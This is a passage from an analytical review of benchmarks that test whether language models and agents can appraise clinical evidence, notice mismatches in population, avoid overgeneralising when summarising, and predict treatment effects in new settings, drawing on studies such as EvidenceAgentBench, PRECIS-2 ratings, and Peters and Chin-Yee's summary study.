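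MedEvidence can catch mismatches in outcome, but it is badly suited to catching mismatches in population because its question format doesn't include a population. For example, one question asks whether methylphenidate reduces fatigue compared with placebo, and the only source is a trial in people with Parkinson's disease. A model can't judge whether those are the right patients without knowing which patients the question is about. EvidenceGRADEr had the same problem two years earlier.

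### Reading a verdict and forming one

Most users ask an assistant a question and let it search for studies, rather than supplying the studies themselves. *EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026) tested this on 65 questions from 50 Cochrane reviews published between July and October 2026. Unlike the MedEvidence questions, these state the population. The four agents (models that can use tools over many steps) ran on open-weight models, which anyone can download, and searched two databases of medical abstracts. Each then submitted the direction and size of the effect, a GRADE certainty rating with reasons, the harms and the sources.

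Another model, Gemma 4, marked the answers criterion by criterion. An answer could earn up to 12 points:

| What the answer had to contain | Points |
|---|---|
| The direction of the effect | 3 |
| The estimate with its confidence interval | 2 |
| A certainty rating within one level of the review's | 2 |
| Wording that fits the certainty | 1 |
| One of the review's reasons for lowering certainty, if it gave any | 1 |
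| At least two relevant sources that the agent had retrieved | 2 |
| The main harm, or a second outcome | 1 |

The score was the share of the available points left after deducting penalties for faults such as invented sources or overclaiming. Gumus drafted the criteria himself, and physicians have not yet finished reviewing them.

Each agent tried every question three times and was free to look up the review. On 40 of the questions, it also made one attempt with the review hidden, along with all other Cochrane reviews and anything published after the review's search date.

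| Agent | Score, review available | Score, review hidden | Answers submitted, review hidden (of 40) | Average score of those answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer | 0.895 | 0.432 | 27 | 0.640 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | 0.888 | 0.570 | 39 | 0.584 |
| Qwen 3.8 | 0.876 | 0.434 | 31 | 0.560 |
| Ornith 1.5 | 0.839 | 0.320 | 20 | 0.621 |

The high scores come mostly from reading the published review's own judgment. When the review was available, the agents retrieved it in 83% to 87% of attempts, but they retrieved on average only 4% to 6% of the publications it cites. Only 2.3% of the answers from agents that had read the review scored below 0.6, which Gumus counts as a failure, compared with 29.8% of the answers from agents that never retrieved it. Reading the review was also associated with a score 0.32 higher on the 42 questions where some attempts had read it and others had not. Comparing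 attempts at the same question is useful because questions with a hard-to-find review might also be harder in other ways.

Finding the latest review and reporting it accurately is useful. One agent found a 2020 Cochrane review that was marked in its record as replaced by newer ones, but didn't look for them. It reported low certainty, while the current review reports high certainty that there is no difference.

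The drop in score when the review was hidden makes the agents look worse at forming their own verdicts than they were. In 43 of the 160 attempts, the agent was still searching when it reached the 40-message limit, so it submitted no answer and scored zero. Gumus gave three of the agents 80 messages on the 24 questions where any agent had run out. Muse Glimmer's score on those questions rose from 0.275 to 0.569 and Ornith's from 0.113 to 0.400, but Qwen's only from 0.379 to 0.451. All three still scored far below the 0.80 to 0.88 they had reached on the same questions with the review available.

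Some of the remaining gap was unavoidable because the agents had neither access to the pooled estimate nor a tool for computing one. An answer that was perfect apart from the estimate would score 0.80 to 0.83, but the submitted answers averaged 0.56 to 0.64, so the agents also lost points on other criteria. Nobody knows how many of those points an expert with the same abstracts would have earned.

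Many of these answers rated the evidence too low. Claude Opus 5.5 classified the faults in a sample of transcripts that over-represented low scores. Among the 17 failed answers it examined from attempts with the review hidden, the main fault was understated certainty in ten and overclaiming in two. In all ten answers that understated certainty, the agent had accurately reported what the permitted evidence showed. A reviewer with access to every trial might rate certainty "moderate" where a careful reader of a few abstracts should rate it "low", so these low ratings aren't necessarily errors of judgement.

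Using new reviews reduced contamination but didn't remove it. An updated review can reach the same conclusion as an earlier version that was in a model's training data. Every agent scored 0.03 to 0.15 higher on questions from reviews with an earlier version than on questions from reviews without one. The evaluation included no frontier models, so stronger assistants may do better in both conditions.

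### The level and the wording

With the review available, the agents lost the points for the certainty level in only 2% to 4% of attempts. This criterion was lenient, because it accepted a rating one level too high or too low. An agent that wrote "moderate" every time would have met it on 55 of the 65 questions. The criterion for reasons was also lenient, because it required only one of the review's reasons. If reviewers had lowered certainty for both imprecision and indirectness, an agent could get the point by mentioning the small number of participants and ignoring the indirectness.

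The agents did worse at wording the conclusion to match the certainty rating. In GRADE's usual wording, a treatment "reduces" an outcome when certainty is high, "probably reduces" it when certainty is moderate and "may reduce" it when certainty is low. When certainty is very low, the evidence is "very uncertain". With the review available, the agents lost the point for wording in 19% to 33% of attempts, more often than any other point. They lost it in 48% of attempts on questions with low-certainty evidence but only 10% where certainty was high. Most of the answers that lost the point had given an acceptable certainty level, and in 78% of them the wording was too strong. Even when agents had read the review, 18% of their answers overstated its conclusion.

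Some of these overstatements may be harmless. Across both conditions, 92 of the 202 were unhedged statements that a treatment makes little or no difference, and Gumus leaves the physicians to decide whether those should lose the point. The other 110 were unhedged claims of some other effect. An agent that correctly lowers its certainty because of a mismatch can still leave out the hedge when it states the result.

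### Relevant but indirect sources

The models that scored EvidenceAgentBench disagreed about how to treat indirect evidence. An answer lost four points, a third or more of the total, if it cited an irrelevant source as though it supported the conclusion. Gemma marked the answers first, and Gumus had a second model, Laguna, re-mark 169 of them. Laguna applied this penalty to 43% of those answers, Gemma to 1%, and a third model to 5%. Laguna and Gemma agreed 93% of the time on everything else.

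The dispute seems to be about sources that are relevant but indirect, such as a trial of the right drug in the wrong patients. Even Gemma, the most lenient of the three, often penalised agents for disclosing that a source was indirect. It imposed the penalty 29 times across all the submitted answers, and in 18 of those cases it wrote that the answer had described the source as indirect or as background. In the transcripts that Claude examined, 5 of the 28 answers that disclosed an indirect source received the penalty, compared with none of the 31 that didn't. Claude's labels for indirect sources are not very reliable, however, since a second Claude model agreed with them only modestly (a kappa of 0.39).

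Gumus doesn't say whether such sources deserve the penalty. By GRADE's standards, a source openly labelled as indirect shouldn't be penalized, because Guyatt and colleagues expect raters to use indirect evidence and sometimes to search for it. A developer who trained or selected agents on a score like Laguna's would reward them for leaving such evidence out, or for citing it without mentioning the mismatch.

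Another criterion would have given credit for a caveat specific to the question, such as one about a subgroup, the comparator or the applicability of the result. For a question about helping psychiatric inpatients stop smoking, the proposed caveat was that the evidence covers counselling combined with nicotine replacement and support after discharge, not the other programmes in the review. This criterion is the part of the test closest to a judgement of transfer, but it doesn't count until a physician has approved each caveat, so it did not affect the published scores.

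Of the 37 failed answers that Claude examined, it classified only one as "wrong population", and that was an attempt by Ornith with the review hidden. This is weak evidence that the agents are good at spotting mismatches, because Claude assigned each answer one main fault, so a mismatch that accompanied a worse fault would not be counted. More importantly, Gumus took every question from a review's own PICO. Any agent that found the review therefore got evidence that the reviewers had already selected to fit the question, and none of the questions asked whether the result would hold for people the review had left out.

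## Do models notice a mismatch of population or setting?

Someone who wants to apply a study can ask a model whether the study's participants and setting match their own, or ask only what the study found and rely on the model to mention any mismatch that matters. The closest tests of direct questions have models score trials with PRECIS-2. For unprompted warnings, the closest tests check whether models' summaries broaden a study's claims. Neither kind of test gave the model a target population to compare with the study.

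### Scoring trials with PRECIS-2

In *Benchmarking Human-AI Collaboration for Common Evidence Appraisal Tools*, Woelfle, Hirt and colleagues (2024) had five models score 56 randomised trials with PRECIS-2, a tool that rates how close a trial is to ordinary practice. For each of the tool's nine features, each model had to quote relevant passages from the trial's paper, explain its reasoning and give a score from 1 to 5. Woelfle and colleagues merged scores of 1 with 2 and 4 with 5, then compared the models' answers with the consensus of two people. All five models are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

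| Rater | Accuracy against the consensus | Kappa | Same answer on a second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55% | 0.04 | 78% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 48% | 0.05 | 61% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 45% | 0.12 | 72% |
| Claude 2 | 44% | 0.01 | 76% |
| GPT-4 | 38% | 0.02 | 63% |
| First human rater | 75% | 0.57 | |
| Second human rater | 73% | 0.55 | |

GPT-3.5 had the highest accuracy, but its kappa was close to zero. Most of the trials in the sample were pragmatic, and Woelfle and colleagues suspect that the smaller models tended to give pragmatic scores, which would raise their accuracy but not their kappa. Claude 3 Opus was the only model whose kappa was clearly above zero, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.06 to 0.19.

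The human raters' lead over the models is smaller than it looks, because each rater helped to decide the consensus. The two raters had given the same score on 57% of items. If each then won half of the disputes, each would match the consensus on about 79% of items, which is close to what happened. A fairer benchmark for the models is the agreement between the two raters, which had a kappa of 0.29, about as low as other trained raters have reached with PRECIS-2. GPT-3.5 almost matched the raters' raw agreement, but no model came near their kappa.

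The models rarely made up their evidence, and their quotations were on average 95% to 99% similar to the source text. When rerun, they also gave the same score more often than the two people agreed with each other. So a user who checked the quotations and ran the model twice would have found little wrong, even though the scores were barely related to the consensus.

The ranking of the models means little because the test can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of its instructions. GPT-4 and Claude 2 came last, but they also received much longer instructions than the others. Woelfle and colleagues gave Claude 2 the full PRECIS-2 toolkit and the paper that introduced it, while three of the models got a single page.

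### Checklists, combined models and human-model pairs

The same models did better on two checklists for systematic reviews: PRISMA, which covers what reviewers should report, and AMSTAR, which covers how they should conduct the review. Two paediatric surgeons had already applied both to 112 reviews in their field. Woelfle and colleagues also paired each model with a human rater, accepted the ratings that matched, and passed the rest to a second person.

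| Tool | First human rater alone | Models alone | Human-model pairs, where they agreed | Passed to a second person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISMA | 89% | 63% to 70% | 89% to 96% | 25% to 41% |
| AMSTAR | 89% | 53% to 74% | 91% to 96% | 27% to 52% |
| PRECIS-2 | 75% | 38% to 55% | 80% to 86% | 70% to 76% |

Woelfle and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of reading each tool requires. Most PRISMA items require checking whether the text contains something, and looking for phrases such as "grey literature" helps a lot with AMSTAR. To score a trial's setting with PRECIS-2, a rater has to know how doctors ordinarily treat such patients, which the trial report may not describe. Even the simpler task remained difficult for later models. In *Large Language Models and the Analyses of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines* (2025), four models judged that reviews met more of the updated PRISMA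 checklist than human experts did, by an average of 23 to 30 percentage points.

Pairing a person with a model saved a lot of work on the two checklists but little on PRECIS-2, where a second person still had to score at least 70% of the items. The gain in accuracy on PRECIS-2 may also be partly due to the mix of trials. Suppose 65% of items are pragmatic and a human rater is right 75% of the time on every kind of item. If the model answers "pragmatic" every time, without assessing the trials at all, at least 85% of the ratings they agree on will still be right. That is about as accurate as the best real pair, which included GPT-3.5.

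The share of PRECIS-2 items passed to a second person is probably overstated. GPT-3.5 matched the consensus on 265 of the 486 items it scored, and the first human rater matched the consensus on at least 361 of them, so both must have matched it on at least 140 of the same items. But Woelfle and colleagues count only 139 items on which GPT-3.5 and the rater agreed. The figures would be consistent if accuracy used merged scores but agreement required exactly the same score from 1 to 5. In that case, using merged scores for agreement too would have sent fewer items to a second person.

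Woelfle and colleagues also tried combining the models' ratings without a person's. They pooled nine sets of ratings, two from each model except GPT-4, which they ran once because it was expensive. When they accepted any score that at least five of the nine sets agreed on, the accepted scores were 64% accurate, and 18% of PRECIS-2 items were left for a person to score (the later journal version gives the lowest share as 29%). When they required all nine to agree, accuracy rose to 79%, but a person had to score 88% of the items. The kappa for the unanimous ratings was 0.49, with a wide confidence interval (0.20 to 0.73) because only 62 ratings were left.

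### Ordinary practice and a named target

Even perfect PRECIS-2 ratings would not show that a model can spot a mismatch, because the tool rates how close a trial is to ordinary practice, not how well it fits the population or setting a user names. Woelfle and colleagues print one of GPT-4's answers, about an Australian trial of a polypill, which combines several heart drugs in one pill. GPT-4 gave the trial 5 out of 5 for setting because participants attended primary healthcare centres, where such patients would normally get their care. That score may well be right, but GPT-4 would have had no reason to change it for a user in a country where most people with heart disease never see a primary care doctor.

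Tools that rate applicability come closer to testing this, since a reviewer has to compare the study with a stated question. Nobody seems to have published a test of any model on the applicability ratings in QUADAS-2 or PROBAST or on other checklists for external validity, or a test of newer models on PRECIS-2. *Large Language Models in Randomized Controlled Trials Design* uses a scale adapted from PRECIS-2 to rate trial designs written by GPT-4 Turbo, but doesn't use it to test whether the model can rate trials itself.

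### Matching patients to trials

Matching patients to trials is a related skill. A model reads a patient's record and a trial's eligibility criteria, the rules on who may take part, and decides whether the patient qualifies. Like judging whether a result transfers, this requires comparing particular people with a study. It is easier to score because the trial's protocol lists the criteria, and a doctor can check each one against the record.

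A patient can meet a trial's criteria even though its result may not apply to her. The invented treatment from the first section prevented 8.4 events per 100 people in a trial where 80% of participants were under 65. A woman of 70 could meet every criterion, since the trial also enrolled older people. But the treatment prevents only 2 events per 100 people in her age group and causes 5 serious bleeds, so she is more likely to be harmed than helped. A model that correctly matched her to the trial and then quoted its average benefit would mislead her.

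The people who join a trial can also differ from the whole population who would qualify for it. Zou and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that this difference can cause a larger error than flaws in how the trial was run.

A study's result may still apply to someone who fails one of its eligibility criteria. Investigators often exclude people for practical reasons, such as living too far from the clinic to attend follow-up visits, and distance may not affect how well a pill works. Eligibility criteria also give little information about the setting, such as whether a patient's local clinic has enough trained therapists.

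### Summaries that widen a study's claims

A user who asks only for a summary can still spot a mismatch if the summary describes who took part and what happened to them. If a trial enrolled men with moderately high blood pressure but the summary reads only "the drug prevents strokes", the user can't tell whether the participants resembled their own patients.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) measured a version of this problem in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*. They define an *overgeneralisation* as a conclusion in a summary that is broader than the conclusions in the original text. They looked for three features, shown here with invented examples.

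| Feature | Narrower wording | Broader wording |
|---|---|---|
| Generic claim about a whole category | 75% of participants slept better | People sleep better |
| Present tense | The drug reduced pain | The drug reduces pain |
| Recommendation | Patients improved after therapy | Doctors should offer therapy |

A text counted as generalised if it had at least one of these features and as restricted if it had none. Peters and Chin-Yee collected 4,900 summaries from ten models. Of these, 4,300 summarised 200 abstracts from leading medical and general science journals, and 600 summarised 100 full medical articles. Two people coded every text, and a third, who didn't know where the texts came from, coded 100 of them. Kappa between coders ranged from 0.79 to 0.95, far higher than for PRECIS-2, presumably because coders agree more easily about grammar than about ordinary practice.

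The clearest comparison uses 100 medical abstracts, 20% of which already contained a generalised conclusion. The table gives the share of summaries with such a conclusion under three prompts. Peters and Chin-Yee did not try every prompt with every model.

| Model | Plain request | "Step by step" | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 76% | 93% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 75% | 80% |
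| LLaMA 2 70B | 51% | | |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 50% | 56% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 68% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | | |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 37% | 46% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 39% | 24% |
| Claude 2 | 19% | | |

Peters and Chin-Yee's headline finding is that DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. To get these figures, they subtracted 20%, the share of original abstracts that were already generalised, from the shares in the table. They also report that LLaMA 3.3's summaries were 39 times as likely as the abstracts to contain a generalised conclusion, but this is a ratio of odds. The share of summaries with such a conclusion was 89%, about four and a half times the 20% for abstracts.

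Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the overall odds of a generalised conclusion, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet the exception. Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that mentioning inaccuracy prompted it, much as telling people not to think of an elephant makes them think of one. But they tried only one wording of the instruction, so the effect might be due to that wording.

They also recommend Claude for summarising research, because none of the three Claude models' summaries differed significantly from the original abstracts. The evidence is weak for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which raised the share of generalised conclusions from 20% to 40%. That increase narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.064), but with only 100 abstracts, this is not a good reason to conclude that there was no effect.

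Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models with human experts on the 100 full articles, each of which had a summary in *NEJM Journal Watch*, where experts summarise new research for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly more likely than the articles to contain a generalised conclusion. The odds of such a conclusion were nearly five times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts' summaries (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that these experts may be more careful than other writers, such as university press officers.

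### Does broader wording mean a wider population?

The three features are only loosely connected to population and setting. Peters and Chin-Yee break down the results by feature for the four older models, and in every row, as many summaries overgeneralised as switched from the past tense to the present. The features overlap because a generic claim is in the present tense by definition. For these models, the main measure is effectively a count of changes in tense.

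Some of those changes leave the study's population the same. Peters and Chin-Yee print nine randomly selected examples. In one, the abstract reported that weight-loss surgery "was associated" with less cancer among adults with obesity, and DeepSeek changed this to "is associated" but kept the same population. Only two of the nine clearly widen the group of people. ChatGPT-4 turned an effect on participants' beliefs about climate change into an effect on the beliefs of "individuals". LLaMA 3.3 reported a result about preventing blood clots after hip and knee replacements but left out that the patients had the operation because of osteoarthritis.

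Wording can also hide mismatches in other parts of the PICO. A trial found that the diabetes drug dulaglutide improved blood sugar control over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 called the drug "effective and safe" for controlling blood sugar in the same population, but left out the length of the trial. A doctor who wants to prescribe the drug for five years can't tell from this description that the result covers only six months.

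The coding can also miss a widened population. If a trial enrolled only men over 50 and a summary reported that the drug "reduced deaths among adults", the coders would find none of the three features. A developer could get a much better score by making a model write in the past tense, which Peters and Chin-Yee recommend, even if its summaries never mentioned who took part.

In the blog post *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch criticises the coding on different grounds. He argues that abstracts are among the most cautious parts of a paper, whereas readers expect a summary to explain what the findings mean, as a discussion section does. If the abstract is the standard, any such explanation counts as an error. Grawitch concludes that the study measures fidelity to a text and can't distinguish exaggeration from reasonable inference. Peters and Chin-Yee largely concede this point, since they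 did not assess whether any of the broader claims were justified. However, Utrecht University's own page about the study, *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, describes the broader conclusions as "inaccurate".

The *Journal Watch* comparison partly answers Grawitch's objection. The experts in that comparison also had to explain the findings to their readers, and they did so without significantly broadening the articles' claims. Grawitch anticipates this point, arguing that summaries for doctors are an unusually restrained genre. He is right, but an unjustified generalisation could also do the most harm when the readers are doctors. His objection is stronger for a student who wants to know why a finding matters than for someone deciding whether to treat a patient.

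### Newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the summary test on models from 2026. Grawitch tried Peters and Chin-Yee's three prompts on their own paper, using ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the models did not reliably produce the kinds of generalisation the paper describes. He calls this an anecdotal check, and one paper is too few to show that the problem has gone away.

In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) studied how newer models interpret broad claims. They asked 432 people, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 to rate how widely 18 one-sentence findings applied, on a five-point scale from "only to the people studied" to "all people". One finding was that statins reduce the risk of major cardiovascular events. Each finding was written in three versions, as a present-tense generic, in the past tense and with a hedge. Each model answered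 50 times.

| Who rated the generic claims | Difference from laypeople's ratings, in points |
|---|---|
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 |
| Psychologists | −0.32 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 |

The models' ratings were 0.7 to 1.0 points higher than those of biomedical researchers. This surprised Peters and colleagues, who had predicted before the study that laypeople would read the claims more broadly than the models would.

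The models also reacted differently to tense. Across all respondents, putting a finding in the past tense lowered the rating by an average of 0.36 points, so the changes of tense in the earlier study probably affect how widely readers apply a result. But tense made almost no difference to the two models' ratings, according to a rough calculation from the published coefficients. A model that treats "reduced" and "reduces" as equally broad is probably less likely to preserve the distinction in a summary.

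These ratings don't show that the models were wrong. Respondents saw a single sentence with no description of the study's participants, so there was no correct answer to compare the ratings with. Someone who knows of many statin trials in different countries could reasonably give the statin claim a high rating, and GRADE's guidance also assumes that relative effects seldom differ much between types of patients. Peters and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate how broad a claim sounds from how broadly the respondent believes it applies.

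In a part of the study more directly relevant to summaries, Peters and colleagues asked how best to report a statistically significant, medium-sized finding about a treatment. Only 6% of people chose the bare generic claim that the treatment "is" effective, while 64% preferred "this study suggests". ChatGPT-5 chose the bare claim 52% of the time, and one of its explanations was that hedging can "dilute the message" for non-expert readers. DeepSeek-V3.1 mostly chose the same wording as people. Both models were current when the study began, so language models do not inevitably prefer broad wording.

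Other evidence on recent models is more favourable but covers a different kind of error. Kokkas and colleagues checked models' answers to 75 questions about papers on viruses and breast cancer for invented or distorted information. They found none from GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, two cases from Gemini 2.5 Flash and seven from GPT-5 Nano. These were structured questions about what a paper contained, not requests for a conclusion that a doctor might act on. When Gumus asked agents for conclusions in EvidenceAgentBench, 18% of the answers overstated a review the agent had read. A model can report a study's details accurately when asked for them and still write a short summary that omits the detail showing that the study covered a different population.

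## Can models predict how an effect changes in a new population?

A prediction about a new population can be checked if someone later runs the trial there. In the ideal test, researchers would give a model the report of a finished trial and a description of a second site, and ask it to predict the effect at the second site. They would then compare the prediction with the results of a trial at that site that came out after the model's training ended. For the AI tutors, the model would get the Sierra Leone report and a description of the Tennessee schools, and a good prediction would be close to 0.06 standard deviations (SD).

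The test would also need to check whether the model predicts better than baseline methods. The simplest baseline assumes that the effect is the same in both places, and a stronger one reweights the first trial's subgroup effects to match the second site's population. The test would need many pairs of trials, since the results of any one pair could differ by chance.

Nobody seems to have published this test for a language model. The closest attempts either trained models on studies from other settings or gave them such studies to read.

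### Learning from other settings

In a public-goods game, players decide how much of their own money to put into a shared pot that benefits the group. *Language Models as Tools for Research Synthesis and Evaluation* (Na and Almaatouq, 2024) tested GPT-4 on predicting the results of 211 experiments with 20 versions of the game, which differed in features such as the number of players. It compared GPT-4's predictions with and without published papers on the game. Providing the papers generally made the predictions worse, especially when it changed GPT-4's answer drastically. None of 25 prominent papers significantly improved the predictions.

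Na and Almaatouq conclude that the papers were internally valid but externally invalid. The result also suggests that GPT-4 couldn't tell when a paper's finding didn't transfer, because a reader who could would have set the finding aside and predicted no worse than before. However, GPT-4 is now old, and the games differed more in their rules than in their players.

In *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026), Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues came closer to testing transfer between populations. They fine-tuned (further trained) four open-weight models on eight vaccination experiments and six surveys, then used them to predict the results of two covid-19 vaccination trials, one in rural Ghana and one in Sweden. A model estimated each participant's probability of vaccination from their personal profile and assigned treatment. The predicted effect was the difference in average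 probability between the treated and control groups.

In Sweden, a payment of 200 kronor raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points. The four models predicted changes of 45, 20, 8 and −5 points. Across all five Swedish treatments, their root-mean-square errors ranged from 8.0 to 19.1 points, while a forecast of no effect would have had an error of 2.3 points. Studies from other settings did not enable these models to predict the Swedish results accurately. But the largest model had only 32 billion parameters, so a frontier model might have made better predictions from the same studies.

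Without extra training, GPT-4o predicted an effect of 4.2 points for the payment. This is close to the 4.7 points found in the data that Batistoni and colleagues set aside for testing, but it matches the effect published for the whole trial. The trial was published before GPT-4o's training ended, so the model may have reproduced that figure from its training data.

### Hiding the drug

A model can predict a drug trial's result quite well without any information about the drug. It may have learned how often patients with ulcerative colitis go into remission, or how strongly people with depression respond to a placebo. *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?* (Koyun, 2026) measures how much of a model's accuracy depends on the treatment.

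The benchmark contains 9,996 comparisons from 7,207 trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, the American trial registry. Each comparison is the difference between a treated group and a control group on the trial's main outcome. Three language models predicted 878 of these differences, all for yes-or-no outcomes in trials that posted results in 2023 or later. They made each prediction twice, once from the registered protocol and once from a version that withheld everything identifying the treatment but kept the disease, the outcome, the eligibility criteria and the type of comparator. The second version is the *intervention-blind baseline*. The score compares the mean squared error (MSE) of the two sets of predictions:

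$$\text{interventional skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{MSE}_{\text{treatment shown}}}{\text{MSE}_{\text{treatment hidden}}}$$

A skill score of 0 means seeing the treatment didn't help, and a negative score means it made the predictions worse. Compared with always predicting the average effect, Claude Sonnet 5 had 46.2% less squared error when the treatment was hidden and 57.0% less when it was shown. Seeing the treatment therefore reduced its error from 53.8% to 43.0% of that baseline's, which gives a skill score of 1 − 43.0/53.8 = 0.20.

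| Predictor | Error removed, treatment hidden | Error removed, treatment shown | Interventional skill (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46% | 57% | 0.20 (0.08 to 0.31) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29% | 35% | 0.08 (−0.01 to 0.17) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 36% | 40% | 0.08 (0.00 to 0.15) |
| Statistical model trained on the registry | 30% | 21% | −0.12 (−0.21 to −0.05) |

Sonnet kept most of its accuracy when the treatment was left out. Its skill could plausibly be anywhere from 0.08 to 0.31, and the smaller models may have none. Sampling error in the trials can't explain the low scores, because even with that error, Sonnet could have scored about 0.82.

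The score understates the models' knowledge of treatments because it measures only what the specific drug adds to the clues in the rest of the protocol. With the treatment hidden, Haiku still named the right class of drug 45% of the time, against 2% by chance. Sonnet's predictions also changed sensibly when Koyun altered the treatment. Swapping the two groups reversed the sign of its prediction in 86% of cases, and substituting an unrelated drug made its predictions worse than hiding the drug did.

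Some of the 0.20 may come from memorized trial results. Only Llama had enough trials from after its training ended to test this, and its skill on those 217 comparisons was 0.01, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.12. That is too imprecise to show whether its skill disappears on unseen trials. Sonnet was also overconfident, since its 90% ranges contained the result only 70% of the time.

Koyun varied the information the model was given about the treatment, but not about the population. A test of transfer could do the reverse, by showing the drug and hiding who took part and where. If the predictions were just as good without that information, the model would not be using it. Nobody seems to have tried this population-blind baseline. It too would leak some of the hidden information, since a drug for Alzheimer's disease, for example, implies elderly patients.

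### Forecasting average effects

Interest in this kind of prediction grew after a 2024 paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. They had GPT-4 simulate how Americans would respond to the materials from 70 survey experiments with 105,165 participants. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, at least as high as human forecasters achieved.

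All those experiments used nationally representative American samples, so the result is not evidence about other populations. The correlation can also be high even if the predictions are the wrong size, since doubling every prediction would leave it unchanged. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) note that the simulated effects were too large. They also cite a comparison covering 156 experiments, in which models produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people.

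Field experiments are a harder test because they measure what people do outside a survey. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) report 78% accuracy in predicting the outcomes of 276 economics field experiments. Experiments that involved ethnicity or social norms were among the hardest to predict, which is discouraging for predicting transfer because norms differ from place to place.

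The best results so far come from Vivalt (2026), *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* She gave models the registrations and analysis plans of studies, nearly all randomised trials, and asked them to predict the size of each effect. The models had no web access, and their training ended before the papers came out. GPT-6 Astra answered 862 questions from 21 papers.

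| Forecast | Mean squared error (SD²) |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
| No effect | 0.040 |

Half of Astra's forecasts were within 0.053 SD of the reported effect. The models' uncertainty ranges were also better calibrated than Sonnet's were for drug trials. For five of the six models, the ranges meant to contain 80% of the results contained 75% to 83%. Vivalt had asked for ranges that allowed for sampling error as well as uncertainty about the true effect, which may have helped.

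For comparison, Vivalt used her earlier collection of development studies to predict each paper's effect from other papers on the same type of programme and outcome, with a median error of 0.093 SD. The two sets of studies differ too much for this to show that a model beats extrapolation from existing trials. Still, each of Astra's forecasts was for a particular programme in a particular place, so it must have estimated their combined effect fairly well. It could have done this without being able to predict how the effect would change if the programme moved. Some questions were about subgroups, but the main scores combine them with the questions about average effects.

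Models have done worse at predicting associations. In *Comparing Observational Exposure-Phenotype Correlations With Large Language Model Predictions*, Patel, Manrai and colleagues asked an OpenAI model to predict the correlations for 1,500 pairs of an exposure (such as a chemical or a food) and a phenotype (a measurable trait such as blood pressure). They compared its predictions with correlations calculated from surveys of 80,000 American adults. The model got the sign right for 65% of the 500 pairs with the strongest statistical support and 43% of the 500 with weaker support. The sizes it predicted correlated only weakly with the real values (a rank correlation of 0.21), and 41% of the references it cited were unverifiable.

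The model's confidence was somewhat informative. It was right about the sign for 73% of the 23 pairs on which it rated the evidence as high, but that is a small sample. An association can also arise without a causal effect. For example, eating fish could be associated with better health because richer people eat more fish and also have better healthcare. And all the data came from one country, so even perfect predictions would not have shown that the model could tell how an association differs elsewhere.

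### Good averages, missed differences

Suppose four programmes each run at two sites. A model has the exact average effect of each programme but no information about the sites, so for each programme it predicts the same effect at both sites.

| Programme | Effect at site A (points) | Effect at site B (points) | Prediction for both sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| 3 | 13 | 7 | 10 |
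| 4 | 11 | 17 | 14 |

The correlation between the eight predicted effects and the eight real ones is 0.83, close to GPT-4's impressive result in 2024. It is this high because the effects vary more between programmes than between sites. But the model misses every change between sites, including programme 1's change from helpful to harmful.

Beating the assumption of equal effects would also be weak evidence that the model can predict how effects differ between sites. Copying each result from site A to site B would give an error of 6 points every time, while the model's error is only 3. To test this ability, researchers would have to compare the predicted change with the real one. Here the model always predicts zero change, although the effect always rises or falls by 6 points.

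*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) tested three small models on data from an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries received one of 11 messages or exercises about climate change, or none. The models simulated each participant from a profile that included country, age and politics. Their simulated answers were about as close to people's real answers as the predictions of two ordinary regression models were. But their estimates of the treatment effects were off by 8.7 to 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, about twice the regressions' error of 4.3 to 4.4. The regressions had the advantage of being fitted to the experiment's own data, which someone asking about a new country wouldn't have.

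Li and Ji checked whether realistic simulated answers go with accurate predicted effects, though they did not score predicted changes between countries. Across countries, the rank correlation between error in the answers and error in the effects was only 0.10. Showing the models real answers from similar people made the simulated answers more realistic but made the predicted effects worse in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. A good match between a model's answers and an existing survey in a new country would therefore be little reason to trust its predicted effects, even though that comparison is the easiest check to run.

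In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned models on individual answers from 210 experiments. This brought the models' simulated answers closer to the real ones in studies they had not seen, but it does not necessarily make the simulated difference between treated and untreated people more accurate.

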